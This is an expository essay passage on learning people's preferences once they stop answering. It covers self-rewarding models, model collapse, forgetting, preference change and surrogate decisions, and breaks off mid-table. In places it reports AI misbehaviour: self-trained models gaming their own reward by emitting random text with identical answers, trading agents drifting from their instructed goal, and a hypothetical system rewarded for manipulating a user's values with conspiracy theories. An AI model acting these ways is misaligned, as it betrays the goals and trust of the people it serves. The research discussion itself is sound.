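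The gains with the top 15 are good evidence that part of GUIDE's shortfall came from how it learned from the ratings, not from the ratings themselves. Both methods used the same person's ratings and continued from the same agent, differing only in how they learned from those ratings. The result with all 50 people shows that a method that learns more from careful ratings may not help with careless ones. *Pref-GUIDE Dataset* (Ji, 2025) provides the agents' training checkpoints, so other researchers can try further methods from the same starting points.

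A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, pools people's judgements by having the 50 individual reward models vote on each pair of clips. The share of votes becomes the label for a new reward model, with each tie counting as half a vote. If 35 models prefer the first clip, 10 prefer the second and 5 score them about the same, the first clip gets (35 + 2.5)/50, or 0.75. Using the share worked better than recording only the winner. Fitting one model to everyone's ratings did better than voting in bowling, but not in the mazes.

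Voting outperformed both GUIDE and the individual version in all three games, both for the top 15 and for all 50. In the two mazes, it also outperformed a reward that experts had designed by hand from the distance to the target and the area explored. The people with the highest test scores made up 30% of the group and supplied between 29.9% and 31.0% of the winning votes, so they did not dominate the vote.

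The success of voting is weaker evidence of how much an agent can learn from one person's record, because each agent learned from 50 people's ratings instead of one person's. Voting also replaces the individual's judgement with the group's. This does little harm in a game where everyone wants the agent to find the treasure. But if a traveller who prefers trains can no longer be asked, a vote among 50 other people's models would reflect their tastes more than hers.

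Neither GUIDE nor Pref-GUIDE reports a collapse like the one Ibarz and colleagues saw. However, 50 minutes of training is short compared with 39 days of play, and the game's own reward may have kept the agents on track.

Both studies also measured success by the game's score, and neither reports asking the 50 people whether they approved of the final agents. Scores and approval can differ, as Ibarz and colleagues found when people replaced the labelling program in some of their runs. In Montezuma's Revenge, the people marked the agent down for dying, which loses no points in the game, and the agent became passive and scored badly. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Those reward models predicted the score badly partly because they had learned what the people wanted. The trainers in GUIDE were asked to judge performance, so their wishes probably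 overlapped with the score. Still, Pref-GUIDE may have scored higher because its reward models were closer to the goal of the game, without being closer to what each trainer wanted.

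## Retraining on the model's own judgements

After people stop answering, a system can keep training by labelling new examples itself. In each round, the policy generates several replies to a prompt and the value model scores them. The system stores the highest- and lowest-scoring replies as a comparison, as though a person had preferred the first to the second. It retrains the policy, and often the value model, on these comparisons, then starts the next round with the updated versions.

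In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple form of self-labelling, in which a model scores each answer by the logarithm of the probability it already gives that answer. With one choice of settings, each round of retraining squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. If a booking system starts by giving the train a 60% chance of being a traveller's favourite and the plane 40%, the train's chance rises to 69%, 84%, 96% and, after four rounds, 99.8%. The traveller has said nothing in the meantime, so 60% is still the right figure. By the data-processing inequality, labels computed from the existing record alone cannot contain more information about her than that record does.

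The false confidence can lead the system to buy tickets when it shouldn't. With the ticket values used earlier (1 for the right ticket, −9 for the wrong one and 0 for none), it should buy only when it is more than 90% sure. After three rounds it starts buying train tickets and loses an average of 3 per trip.

Fu and colleagues prove that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over successive rounds of retraining. But they measure success by how much probability the model assigns to its own most likely answer, so a booking system that assigned nearly all its probability to the train would count as a success even if the traveller preferred the plane.

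### Why it can still help

Self-labelling can improve a system that makes poor use of the information it already has. Suppose a policy writes a good itinerary 20% of the time, and the value model always scores good itineraries above bad ones. If the policy writes ten independent drafts, there is an 89% chance that at least one is good. Training the policy on the highest-scoring draft each time makes it write good itineraries far more often, although the system has received no new information about the traveller.

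Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. It works because language models are often better at checking an answer than at producing one. In tests of seven models on six tasks, the researchers had each model write 50 answers and kept the one to which it assigned the highest probability. This often beat the usual method of picking the most likely next word fragment at each step. The gain depends on the model already giving good answers some probability, and giving better answers a higher one. If the value model is wrong about the traveller, checking more drafts only selects itineraries that fit the mistake better.

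### Labels from another language model

Labels from a different language model can add information that is not in the record, because they also reflect that model's training text and often other people's comparisons.

Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the best-known example. Developers write a list of principles, and a language model uses them to criticise and rewrite its own replies. The model also uses the principles to pick the better of two replies, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. The principles carry information from the people who wrote them, and the model interprets them using what it learned from its training text. Bai and colleagues still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness. In 2023, Harrison Lee and colleagues compared AI feedback with human feedback and found that they worked about equally well.

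How often a model's judgements agree with people's depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to grade replies out of 5 and compared its rankings with people's. The model agreed with people on 65.1% of pairs when instructed to award a point for each of five qualities, such as relevance and clarity, but on only 26.6% when instructed to choose from five described grades, presumably because it then gave many replies the same grade.

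AI feedback is mostly evidence about people in general. A language model may have learned that most people prefer a three-hour train journey to a flight, but not that a particular traveller gets sick on trains.

### Self-rewarding models

Yuan and colleagues used one language model as both the policy and the judge. They first trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. An earlier version of the model had written the grading examples, and the researchers kept only those that ranked replies in the same order as people had.

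For each new prompt, the model wrote four replies and graded each one three times. The replies with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair, and direct preference optimisation trained the next version on about 4,000 such pairs. A second round used about 7,000. The share of replies that beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading commercial model, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after the first round and 20.4% after the second.

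GPT-4 picked the winning replies, and the average reply had more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed to the wins. They also judged replies to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and saw the same trend. Rankings by other people, held out of training, provide better evidence. The model's agreement with those rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although it received no new human labels. The test set had only 541 examples, so chance may explain part of the rise. Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to run out eventually, but they stopped after two rounds of self-labelling.

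Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found one reason why the gains run out. They ran four rounds with a smaller Llama model and had GPT-4o-mini, another commercial model, score the stored pairs. The gap between the preferred and the rejected reply shrank ninefold, because training improved the worst replies along with the best. Direct preference optimisation learns from the difference between the two replies, so it had less and less to learn from. To fix this, they took many of the rejected replies from the original model and some of the preferred ones from a version trained one step ahead. After two rounds, the model won 29.4% of comparisons on a standard test, against 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with about the same amount of computing.

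A more ambitious design, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), has kept improving for longer. It trains one language model to write hard tasks, another to answer them, and a reward model to judge the answers. The reward model learns from pairs of answers ranked by how they were produced, instead of by its own scores. For example, the system assumes that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt.

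With 4-billion-parameter models, the average score on open-ended tasks rose from 9.6 to 20.8 over ten rounds and was still rising at the end. Two rival methods peaked after two rounds. When Chu and colleagues kept the reward model frozen, the system did almost as well for three rounds, then levelled off and finished 4.4 points lower. As with GPT-4 above, language models judged the open-ended tasks.

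The assumption about subtasks was often wrong at first. When Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial language model, compared the answers, it preferred the assembled ones only 21% of the time in the first round. The figure passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%. Labels of this kind contain the designers' assumption about what makes an answer good. That assumption is reasonable for explaining a scientific idea, but it can't show whether a traveller prefers the train. The reward model had also already learned from a large collection of preferences that people helped to curate, although the paper's full title describes evolution "from Zero Data".

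### Can the value model improve too?

Two projects from 2026 focus on the reward model itself. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that writes a short critique of two replies before choosing between them. The model judges each pair eight times. Its label combines the average of those verdicts with the labels it gave the same pair in earlier rounds, and the system skips the pair if the two cancel out. The model earns a reward for agreeing with the label, and a small bonus if its critique resembles its other critiques of the pair.

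Across five benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 68.6% to 71.0% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 70.9% to 73.5% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Similar training on labelled comparisons raised the larger model's accuracy only to 72.5%. On the benchmark made up of votes by Chatbot Arena users, the larger model's agreement with people rose from 63.8% to 67.7%. The extra agreement presumably came from information about people that the model had learned in its earlier training but had not been using well.

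*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu et al., May 2026) describes a way to improve a reward model while the policy trains. At each step, the policy writes a group of replies to a prompt. The reward model scores each reply and estimates the average score for that prompt. The method treats replies that score well above the estimate as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, and ignores those close to it. Training the reward model on these examples pushes the good and bad scores further apart, and the updated reward model then trains the policy.

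| Accuracy of the reward model | Six-benchmark average | Votes by human users |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| After training with a weaker policy's replies | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| After training with a stronger policy's replies | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| Using the group's actual average score, weaker policy | 69.0% | 62.4% |
| Using the group's actual average score, stronger policy | 68.6% | 60.0% |

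The gains on the human votes are close to zero, and in one case negative, so most of the improvement was on the other benchmarks. In the last two rows, a slightly simpler method made the reward model much worse than it was before retraining. The improved reward model helped to train better policies, but GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and Wang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a study with people would give stronger evidence.

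### When the model learns to agree with itself

Experiments in mathematics show what can happen over longer runs, because the answers can be checked. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded the solutions that reached the most common answer. On two of three problem collections, the model at its best performed as well as one trained with the true answers. On the third, accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward the model gave itself jumped.

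By then the model was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer, whatever the problem. This earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree. A small set of problems with known answers would show when to stop training. For human preferences, a developer could hold back part of the record of people's judgements for this purpose, but those judgements would be of old replies and might miss faults that appear only in new ones.

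Later studies have found the same pattern. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), majority voting improved only models that already specialised in mathematics, and another model collapsed after 500 steps on science questions. Rewarding a model for its own certainty led to collapse in every setting tested. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) reports that an agent working with images did best after five or six rounds, then got worse as the quality of the training questions it generated fell. *J-Zero*'s ten rounds come to only 150 training steps for the model that answers, so its steady gains don't show that it would avoid a later collapse.

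### Copies of copies

Model collapse is a related problem in systems that learn from their own outputs, and it occurs even when nobody selects or scores those outputs. In work published in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained each version of a model only on data that the previous version had generated. According to *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024), they demonstrated collapse in several kinds of model, including language models. Rare cases tend to disappear first, because a finite sample often contains none of them.

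Suppose a heating company has asked 100 people what temperature they like at home. In the whole population, preferences follow a bell curve with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 2°C. The company fits a bell curve to the 100 answers by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those answers most probable. It then deletes the answers, draws 100 simulated ones from the curve, fits a new curve to those, and repeats the process.

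Maximum likelihood slightly underestimates the spread, because it measures distances from the sample's own mean, which is always a little closer to the sample than the true mean is. With n answers, the expected variance after t rounds is

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^t

With n = 100, the curve loses an average of 1% of its variance per round, so after 100 rounds it has on average 0.99^100, or about 37%, left. A few runs that keep much more variance raise this average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. The centre also moves, because each sample's mean differs slightly from the mean of the curve it was drawn from. In the original curve, about 1 person in 44 likes a home warmer than 24°C. With 37% of the variance left and the centre still at 20°C, the figure would be about 1 in 2,000.

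This was a loss of information because the company deleted the 100 answers. If it had kept them, it could have refitted the first curve at any time.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) examines what happens when each new batch is added to a pool that still contains the original data. The hundredth batch then makes up only 1% of the pool, so its errors shift the result only 1% as much as they would if it replaced the pool. For the centre of the heating curve, the expected squared error is at most about 1.64 times that of the first fit (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), however many rounds follow. The paper proves a bound of this kind for a regression problem where the error would grow in proportion to the number of rounds if each batch replaced the last.

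| What the heating company does | Expected variance left | Typical error in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the 100 answers once and stops | 99% | 0.20°C |
| Runs 100 rounds, adding each batch to the pool | 98% | 0.26°C |
| Runs 100 rounds, replacing the data each time | 37% | 1.6°C |

Pooling prevents the collapse but is still slightly worse than fitting the real answers once and stopping. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites other work with the same result, where too much generated data in the pool can leave a model worse than one trained on the real data alone. If the company corrects its estimate of the spread by dividing by 99 instead of 100, the average variance stays constant, but the expected squared error in the centre still grows without limit when it replaces the old data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes a similar divergence when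 every round uses the same number of samples.

Fresh data can also help, if there is enough of it. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a type of image generator that receives some new real data in every round. With only 10% real data, the generator's outputs gradually spread out instead of narrowing, so collapse does not always reduce variety. Fresh data about values has to come from people, but anyone who has kept the original record can add it back to the training data.

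These results apply only partly to self-labelled preferences, because the heating company draws its samples at random, while a self-rewarding system keeps the replies that score best. This selection can improve quality, but it can also spread the value model's mistakes.

### Overwritten preferences

Training a value model on a different task can also damage it, an effect researchers call forgetting. A network uses the same weights for everything it has learned, and training on a new task changes them even if the old task still depends on them.

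Suppose a booking system scores a trip by adding twice its comfort to its speed. The train rates 3 for comfort and 1 for speed, and the plane rates 1 and 3, so the train scores 7 and the plane 5. This matches the traveller's stored choices. The developers then train the same model to book urgent deliveries, and it learns to count speed twice and comfort once. Now the plane scores 7 and the train 5. The traveller's choices are still on the disk, so the developers can correct the error.

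Liang and colleagues measured an effect of this kind while testing alternatives to self-labelling. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to imitate the labels in the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. Its accuracy rose from 78.6% to 79.8% on a general preference benchmark, but fell from 50.0% to 43.7% on a benchmark that tests whether a judge can recognise the better answer to difficult questions. The model lost some of its general judgement rather than its knowledge of one person's tastes, but a network stores both in its weights.

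The usual remedy is replay, which mixes some of the old examples into the new training. In 2022 OpenAI found that training InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human preferences made it worse at some older language tasks. Including some of the original training text greatly reduced the damage. For the booking system, replay would mean mixing the traveller's earlier choices in with the delivery examples. The model would also need to know which kind of trip it was scoring, because no single pair of weights for comfort and speed suits both.

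Replay needs the original comparisons. A developer who has deleted them could use an old copy of the value model to label examples instead, but its labels would repeat that copy's mistakes. If the old copy is gone too, there may be no way to recover the forgotten preferences.

### Drifting from a stated goal

A system can also stray from what people asked for without any retraining. A language model working as an agent reads its instructions together with a growing history of its own actions, and the history can start to influence it more than the instructions do. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated stock-trading job. All the agents tended to drift further from their goal when they worked for a long time under pressure to do something else.

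In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models. Each agent had instructions to maximise profit but received messages and news urging it to buy low-emission stocks instead. The researchers measured drift as roughly the share of the money in the wrong stocks. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, drifted, but the seven newer models, all from 2025, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

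The newer models did less well when they took over a job after GPT-4o-mini had strayed from the goal. Over the next ten steps, some kept moving money into the wrong stocks, and others seemed to recognise the right goal but didn't fully pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In a related test, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited. The agents had the original instruction throughout, so the system had not lost any information about what people wanted. Instead, they treated earlier actions as a guide to what to do next, much as a self-labelling system treats its own output as evidence.

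How a model responded to conflicting instructions did not reliably predict whether it would drift. Qwen3-235B, for example, usually followed its original instructions when a user directly contradicted them, but it still picked up GPT-4o-mini's drift. Clearer wording sometimes helped. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions stated that it had to use the whole budget, including the stocks it already held. Someone who is about to become unreachable has to anticipate such details.

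## When people change and the record does not

The trading agents strayed from their goal although their instructions stayed the same. Conversely, a system can keep exactly what it learned from someone while she comes to want something else. Her old answers then describe her less and less accurately.

Take the traveller who chose the train all three times, when each answer had an 80% chance of being right. A learner can be 98.5% sure that she preferred the train that day. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that her preference switches, in either direction. If c is the learner's confidence about the day she answered, its confidence about her preference n years later should be

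0.5 + (c − 0.5) × 0.8ⁿ

The 0.8 is 1 − 2 × 0.1, because a switch takes probability from one option and gives it to the other.

| Years since she answered | Confidence that she preferred the train then | Confidence that she prefers it now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 98.5% | 89% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 81% |
| 5 | 98.5% | 66% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 55% |

On average, three such answers provide 0.594 bits of information about what she wants on the day she gives them, but only about 0.05 bits about what she wants five years later. With the ticket values used earlier, buying is worthwhile only above 90% confidence, so the system should stop buying after one year. If it continues, by the fifth year it loses an average of 2.4 per trip.

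A learner that ignores the possibility of change keeps the train at 98.5% throughout, and it also adjusts too little if she comes back. If she returns after five years and picks the plane, that learner still gives the train 94%, because it gives her new answer the same weight as each of her three earlier ones. A learner that allowed for change would give the train 33%.

### Who should get the kidney

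The 10% rate is invented. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much people's answers to moral questions vary over a short period. They asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life gained, number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. People could complete up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, and the results cover only them.

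Six of the cases appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order so that people would not recognise them. On average, people differed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were least consistent on cases that set many features against each other, and people who took more features into account were also less consistent.

These percentages are lower than the rate at which two of a person's answers to the same question disagree. Someone who picks patient A in eight of ten presentations departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, but two of her ten answers chosen at random differ 36% of the time.

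Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers from each session. They checked how often the models from two sessions picked the same patient in 10,000 random comparisons. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the link was weak (ρ = −0.12, on a scale where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect one). Elapsed time accounts for little more than 1% of the variation in agreement. Two models fitted to 60 inconsistent answers each would disagree somewhat even if the person had not changed, so only the trend over time is evidence of change.

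They next divided people at the median on two measures, the consistency of their answers and the agreement between their session models. The most stable group, above the median on both, had 147 people, and the least stable group, below it on both, had 153. Bradley–Terry networks fitted to each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable group. When they trained one language model, GPT-2, on everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 points, but the model predicted every group less accurately than the individual networks did.

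An inconsistent person is hard to predict even on the same day, so the 16-point gap does not by itself show that value models go out of date. In a better test, the network was trained on one session and checked on later ones. In the least stable group, errors became more frequent with the number of comparisons since training. The rise was significant when the training data came from the first, third or fourth session, and just short of significant for the second. Errors rose less in other groups.

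A constant level of inconsistency would not produce a rise, but tiredness could. A network trained on the fourth session had only the fifth left to predict, so the rise for that network happened within a single session. Tiredness explains that rise at least as easily as a change in moral outlook does.

The study covered at most two weeks, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. The participants were also laypeople judging invented patients, and doctors making real decisions might answer differently. Only a third of those who passed the attention checks stayed for three sessions, and the people who left may have been less consistent.

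### Four reasons for a different answer

If a woman chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Friday, she may have made a mistake, been tired, come to understand the problem better or changed her moral view. The stored answers are the same in all four cases, but a system should treat the cases differently.

| Cause | What would point to it | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | She disagrees with herself as often within a session as between sessions | Average her answers |
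| Fatigue | Her answers become faster and less consistent late in a session, then recover in the next one | Rely on her rested answers |
| Learning | Her answers settle down with practice or after she sees results, and she prefers the later ones | Use the later answers |
| Moral change | She is consistent within each period but differs between them, and can give a reason | Decide which period counts |

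Some people in the kidney study relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that they may have been saving effort, in which case a system should probably ignore the change, or working out what they cared about, in which case it should probably follow it. They conclude that an individual's choices alone are rarely enough to tell why she changed.

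Random error in people's answers makes real change hard to detect. If an answer to a two-option question matches the person's view 80% of the time, two answers from someone who has not changed will differ 32% of the time. If 10% of people switch views between the two occasions, that rises only to 36%. Telling those rates apart takes nearly 700 people, even if the researchers know the 32% exactly. Asking each question twice in a session helps, because disagreement between those answers gives an estimate of the noise. The kidney study repeated questions within sessions, though its main results combine disagreements within and between sessions. If a record has only one answer to each question, a later analyst can't separate noise from change.

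People can also revise a judgement because they have learned a fact. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then asks again when they do something related, such as booking the trip they had discussed. Eight people used it for two weeks and supplied 71 follow-up ratings. Most changes in their trust ratings were downward, and participants attributed them to checking what the chatbot had told them, not simply to the passing of time. They presumably wanted reliable advice both times and had found out that some of it was unreliable. The study is too small to show how common this is, but it suggests that a record of first impressions can be a poor guide to people's values even if those values never change.

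### Changes over decades

A two-week study is weak evidence about a record that a system may use for years. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined repeated measurements of attitude to risk from 33 long-running studies, covering 579,114 people with up to about 20 years between measurements.

Their model separates measurement error from real change. It estimates a measure's reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Reliability averaged 0.61 when people described how willing they were to take risks, but only 0.25 for tasks in which they made choices, such as picking between lotteries. For questions about how often people did risky things, it ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for unethical behaviour.

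With a reliability of 0.25, two rounds of the same task would have a correlation of only about 0.25 even if nobody changed. A researcher who expected a correlation near 1 would wrongly conclude that people's attitudes had changed almost completely. A record of a few choices between lotteries is therefore a poor guide to someone's attitude to risk twenty years later, partly because such choices measure that attitude poorly even at the time.

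The time between measurements explained 6.8% of the variation in the retest correlations, compared with 13.5% for the area of life measured and 18.8% for the study the data came from. Most of the data came from shorter intervals, so time could still matter a lot over decades. The results suggest that no single rate of ageing would suit every kind of preference.

Correlations also miss changes that everyone shares. If everyone became more cautious by the same amount, the correlation would not change, but every stored value model would become wrong in the same direction. Different measures of risk preference agreed poorly with one another, so the fact that people describe themselves consistently over time is weak evidence that their choices are stable.

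### Whose values should count?

Even a perfect account of how someone's preferences changed would not determine which of those preferences a system should follow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food.

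Carroll and colleagues model a person as having a state of mind, θ, which determines her reward function, R_θ. Both can change over time, and the system's actions may change them. The designer must choose which θ's reward function to use to score each step. They compare eight rules for making this choice, on the generous assumption that the system knows every possible θ and how each one leads to the next.

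One rule is to score every step by the values the person held at the start. A reward model fitted once and then frozen comes close to this. The rule is appealing because a system that ignores people's later values should gain nothing from changing them. The main objection is that the rule can stop people from changing when they should. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns Charlie's preferences while he still approves of unhealthy habits of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those habits, although he would otherwise have come to question them.

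That objection is much weaker once someone has died, because she can no longer change her mind. But the record may be much older than her last opinions. If a woman answered questions at 30 and died at 70, it is hard to see why her views at 30 should override her views at 70 just because a system stored the earlier ones.

Another rule scores each step by the values the person holds at that moment, on the grounds that they are the one living through it. But this rule can reward a system for changing the person's values. In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100, so the total is positive by the third. Scoring every step by Bob's final values is worse still, because it ignores his original objection.

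The rule based on present values gives no guidance for someone who has died, because she has none. If the scoring stops at her death, respecting her will and ignoring it score the same. Anyone who thinks a will should bind the living must give some weight to past values, and the obvious choice is the last ones she held. Nobody can manipulate those after her death, but training a system to satisfy them would reward it for shaping them while she was alive.

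A third position is that a system should follow what people would endorse on reflection. Carroll and colleagues include Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, in this group. This standard applies to the dead as easily as to the living. But someone has to choose the ideal state of mind, which is itself a moral judgement, and the person may never have come close to it. A living person can at least reject the result. If she has died, two ways of imagining her further reflection could give opposite answers, and nobody could ask her which one she recognised as her own.

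The three positions give different figures for the same traveller, using the 10% yearly chance of a switch.

| Whose values count | Answered five years ago and still alive | Answered five years ago and died two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Hers when she answered | 98.5% for the train | 98.5% for the train |
| Her present ones | 66% | She has none |
| The last ones she held | The same as her present ones | 81%, however long ago she died |
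| Those she would endorse on reflection | No figure without further assumptions | No figure without further assumptions |

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, under which the system may act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as having no system. This can work for a dead person if the versions are those she actually went through. But if she preferred the train when young and the plane when old, and each version hated the other's choice, the system couldn't buy either ticket. The rule also requires defining what it means to do nothing, which is hard when someone has to inherit her house.

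Carroll and colleagues find that all eight rules either risk harmful influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. For someone who has died, I think using her last values raises fewer of these objections than the alternatives, provided no system shaped them. People can also say in advance which of their future opinions should count, as they do in some instructions about medical treatment. Alice tried to do this, and a developer could store such a request with her other answers, though it would still reflect one version of her judging the others.

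### Remedies and their assumptions

One simple remedy is to give recent answers more weight. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Son and colleagues that does this when training a model directly on people's comparisons. The method assumes that newer answers are closer to what people want now, which may not hold if someone was tired or ill when they gave the newest ones.

Giving older answers less weight soon stops helping once no new answers arrive. Suppose each answer loses 20% of its weight every year. After five years without new answers, every weight is about a third of what it was, but their proportions haven't changed, so neither have the best-fitting scores. If the record covers ten years, weighting can bring the model closer to what someone wanted at the end of that period, but no closer to what she wants now. A Bayesian learner that discounts its evidence does become less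 certain, but the discount rate is then a guess about how fast people change. Keeping only answers from the past year is even less useful, because after a year without new ones the system has none left.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes forgetting more selectively. Its system chooses one of several chatbot replies for a user and receives her rating of that reply only. It predicts a rating for each reply and estimates how uncertain its predictions are for replies with similar features. Each new rating reduces that uncertainty. If the prediction was further off than usual for that user, the system adds some uncertainty back, in proportion to the square of the error, and tries such replies more often.

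The method assumes that most of a person's preferences stay the same when some of them change. If a user who liked short replies starts to want long ones, the system should relearn that preference without forgetting that she likes formal language. Uniform forgetting, which discounts everything the system has learned equally, would make it less sure of both. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that when about 5 of 128 features change, uniform forgetting has to add roughly 25 times as much uncertainty in total to have the same effect on those five. Their calculation assumes that the system was about equally certain of all 128.

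They tested the method on ratings that 1,500 people had given to replies from 21 language models. To simulate change, they reversed every rating given by some of the people after the initial training. The table gives the average rating of the chosen replies, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data.

| System | Nobody reversed | 25% reversed | 50% reversed | 75% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
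| Selective forgetting | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| Learns from new ratings but never explores | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| Never updates | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Picks at random | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

When half the people had their ratings reversed, the best version that kept only recent ratings scored 0.560, well below selective forgetting. But reversing all of someone's ratings is a complete change of taste, so the experiment mainly tests whether the system can tell which people have changed, and is weaker evidence that it can preserve the unchanged part of one person's tastes. The gains also took time to appear. After a single pass with half the people reversed, selective forgetting led the system that never explores by only 0.4 points, which could be chance.

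Selective forgetting needs new ratings, because the system has to compare its prediction with what the person now says. When the ratings stop, its confidence stays the same and it stops updating. After three-quarters of the people had reversed their preferences, a system that never updated did worse than random choice, because it kept picking what most of them now disliked. Updates lag even when feedback continues. *PREFER*, a 2026 study of personalised review summaries, tested two learners on a simulated user whose interest moved gradually from one aspect of a product to another. Both fell behind because feedback arrived only after each summary, and one recovered only weakly.

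Only an explicit model of the change can keep adjusting without new answers, as the formula for the traveller does. It cannot reveal whether she has switched, but the system can use it to decide when to stop buying tickets. Its results depend on the assumed rate of switching. If 2% of such people switch each year instead of 10%, confidence in the train after five years is 90% instead of 66%, and if 30% switch, it is about 50%. Her three answers all come from a single day and contain no information about the rate, so it has to be estimated from other people or from her own earlier history. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in practice a system would have to learn how people's values change.

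Mistaking noise for change would make a record seem to go out of date much faster than it does. Suppose researchers question people twice, a year apart, and 32% give a different answer. The same result would occur if nobody had changed and each answer were right 80% of the time. Anyone who treated the 32% as a yearly chance of switching would consider the traveller's answers worthless after five years, when they might be as accurate as when they were given.

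The direction of change matters as well. If people switch both ways equally often, confidence that the traveller prefers the train falls towards 50% but never below it, so the best guess stays the same. Suppose instead that 10% of those who prefer the train switch to preferring the plane each year and nobody switches back. After seven years, the chance that the traveller still prefers the train is 47%, so a system that had to book a trip should choose the plane, even though she has never picked it. This reasoning holds only if she is as likely to switch as the people the 10% figure came from.

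## Predicting the answers of people who cannot be asked

Hospitals have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. When a patient is in a coma or has advanced dementia, doctors usually ask a surrogate, either a relative or someone the patient named beforehand, to decide on treatment. The usual standard, known as substituted judgement, is to choose what the patient would have chosen, so the surrogate has to use what he knows about her to predict her choice on a question she may never have answered.

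### How often relatives are right

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz and two colleagues, combined 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of someone in a coma, so the studies used patients who could still speak. Each patient said what treatment she would want in various hypothetical situations, and her surrogate separately predicted her answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler quote one of these situations in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). A stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, and she is unlikely to wake. The question is whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

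The review covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who supplied 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment did not improve accuracy.

Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a similar median of 71%, with about half the studies between 64% and 75%. However, five of the articles they reviewed linked planning or talking about a patient's wishes to better predictions, so the evidence on whether conversations help is mixed. In one experiment with only 14 pairs, every surrogate who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description. Some errors may therefore occur because surrogates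 misjudge what the illness is like, rather than what the patient would want.

A figure like 68% means little unless we know how easy the questions were. A 2013 study of 200 pairs, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, illustrates this. The last column below, calculated from the study's counts, shows how often someone would have been right by predicting the most common answer for every patient.

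| Choice after a stroke | Surrogates' accuracy | Most common answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
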